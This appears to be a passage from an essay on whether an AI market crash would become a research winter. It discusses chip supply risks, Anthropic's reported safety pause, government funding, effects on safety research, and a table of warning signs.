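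War or a blockade could cut off the supply of advanced chips, many of which come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC. If chips last five years and their ages are evenly spread, the world would lose a fifth of its current stock each year, leaving 40% after three years. Progress would slow sharply, and spending would fall because there would be little to buy. But this would not be a winter in the usual sense, because governments would probably spend heavily on new chip factories and AI would attract more interest than ever.

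### Why a pause for safety is not a winter

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, smaller research projects are continuing, and Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied in January.

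In a winter, researchers can't get money for work they want to do. Anthropic, by contrast, chose to delay training its latest model 11 days after raising at least $81 billion. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei also rejected a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Calls for a slower pace can still frighten investors. AI and chip shares fell worldwide after Amodei made a similar appeal in September, though chip shares recovered within about a week. Világgazdaság suggests that shareholders may even benefit from the November delay, because Anthropic could focus on making money from its existing models.

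Amodei has proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help develop a more powerful one. Investors could easily tolerate that, but a much longer pause might lead to a winter. If regulators blocked all larger models for three years, many investors who had paid for rapid growth would leave. A company that was running out of money might also present a budget cut as a safety measure. To distinguish this from a real safety pause, outsiders should check whether the company's total research spending and staff have fallen.

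### Rivalry between states

One of Amodei's reasons for continuing to develop AI is that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He estimates that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. With a lead that small, a government that let its research collapse could quickly fall behind, so rivalry is a good reason to expect public funding to continue.

It didn't protect AI in 1987, however, when DARPA cut its AI funding while Japan's Fifth Generation project still had five years to run.

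Governments would also struggle to replace private money at its present scale. Replacing half of the four largest hyperscalers' planned capex would cost $375 billion a year, while DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative cost about $1 billion over ten years. Governments would be more likely to protect military projects and leading research groups than to rescue the neoclouds.

### What a winter would do to AI safety

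Todd expects a crash to hurt AI safety research because many of its donors hold shares in AI companies, and their other investments would probably fall at the same time. People who have warned about powerful AI could look like alarmists, and new laws would be harder to pass for some years because the problem would seem less urgent. He thinks a 50% fall in AI shares might push back his estimate for transformative AI by a couple of years, which would partly make up for the damage by giving researchers more time.

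Remmelt thinks a crash would be an opportunity to restrict AI companies. He expects their executives to be short of money and distracted, and the public to be angry about waste and harm. He also worries that researchers with cheap compute and less pressure to release products would invent more efficient methods, so a winter could lead to faster progress later.

Both assume that politicians' interest in regulation will depend on the market. But in the US, local restrictions on data centers spread rapidly in the first half of 2026, while chip shares were still rising to their June peak. Opponents won those restrictions without a crash, and many worry more about electricity bills than about whether AI will do what was promised. Todd's concern about donors is easier to accept because it follows directly from what they own.

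### Signs that a crash is becoming a winter

Croucher recommends watching companies' spending plans, their free cash flow and the extra interest on hyperscalers' debt. These will show whether the financial damage is spreading, but researchers could keep working through much of it. The following signs relate more directly to research.

| What to watch | The crash stays mostly financial | The crash becomes a winter |
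|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Rents fall and new users take the spare capacity | Rents fall and many chips stand idle |
| Largest training runs | Stay about as large because compute gets cheaper | Shrink at most leading laboratories for two years |
| Failed AI companies | Buyers keep the research teams | Buyers keep the products and dismiss the researchers |
| Business customers | Switch to cheaper models | Stop using AI and spend the money elsewhere |
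| Public research funding | Stays level or rises | Falls in several countries |
| Researchers and students | Move to other AI employers | Leave for other subjects |

Idle chips and layoffs of research teams would probably be visible within months. A fall in student numbers would take longer to show, since they took about seven years to halve after the internet crash. A single sign could have an innocent explanation, such as laboratories training smaller models because they had found a more efficient method. If chips stood idle while researchers left the field, a shortage of money would be a much more likely cause.
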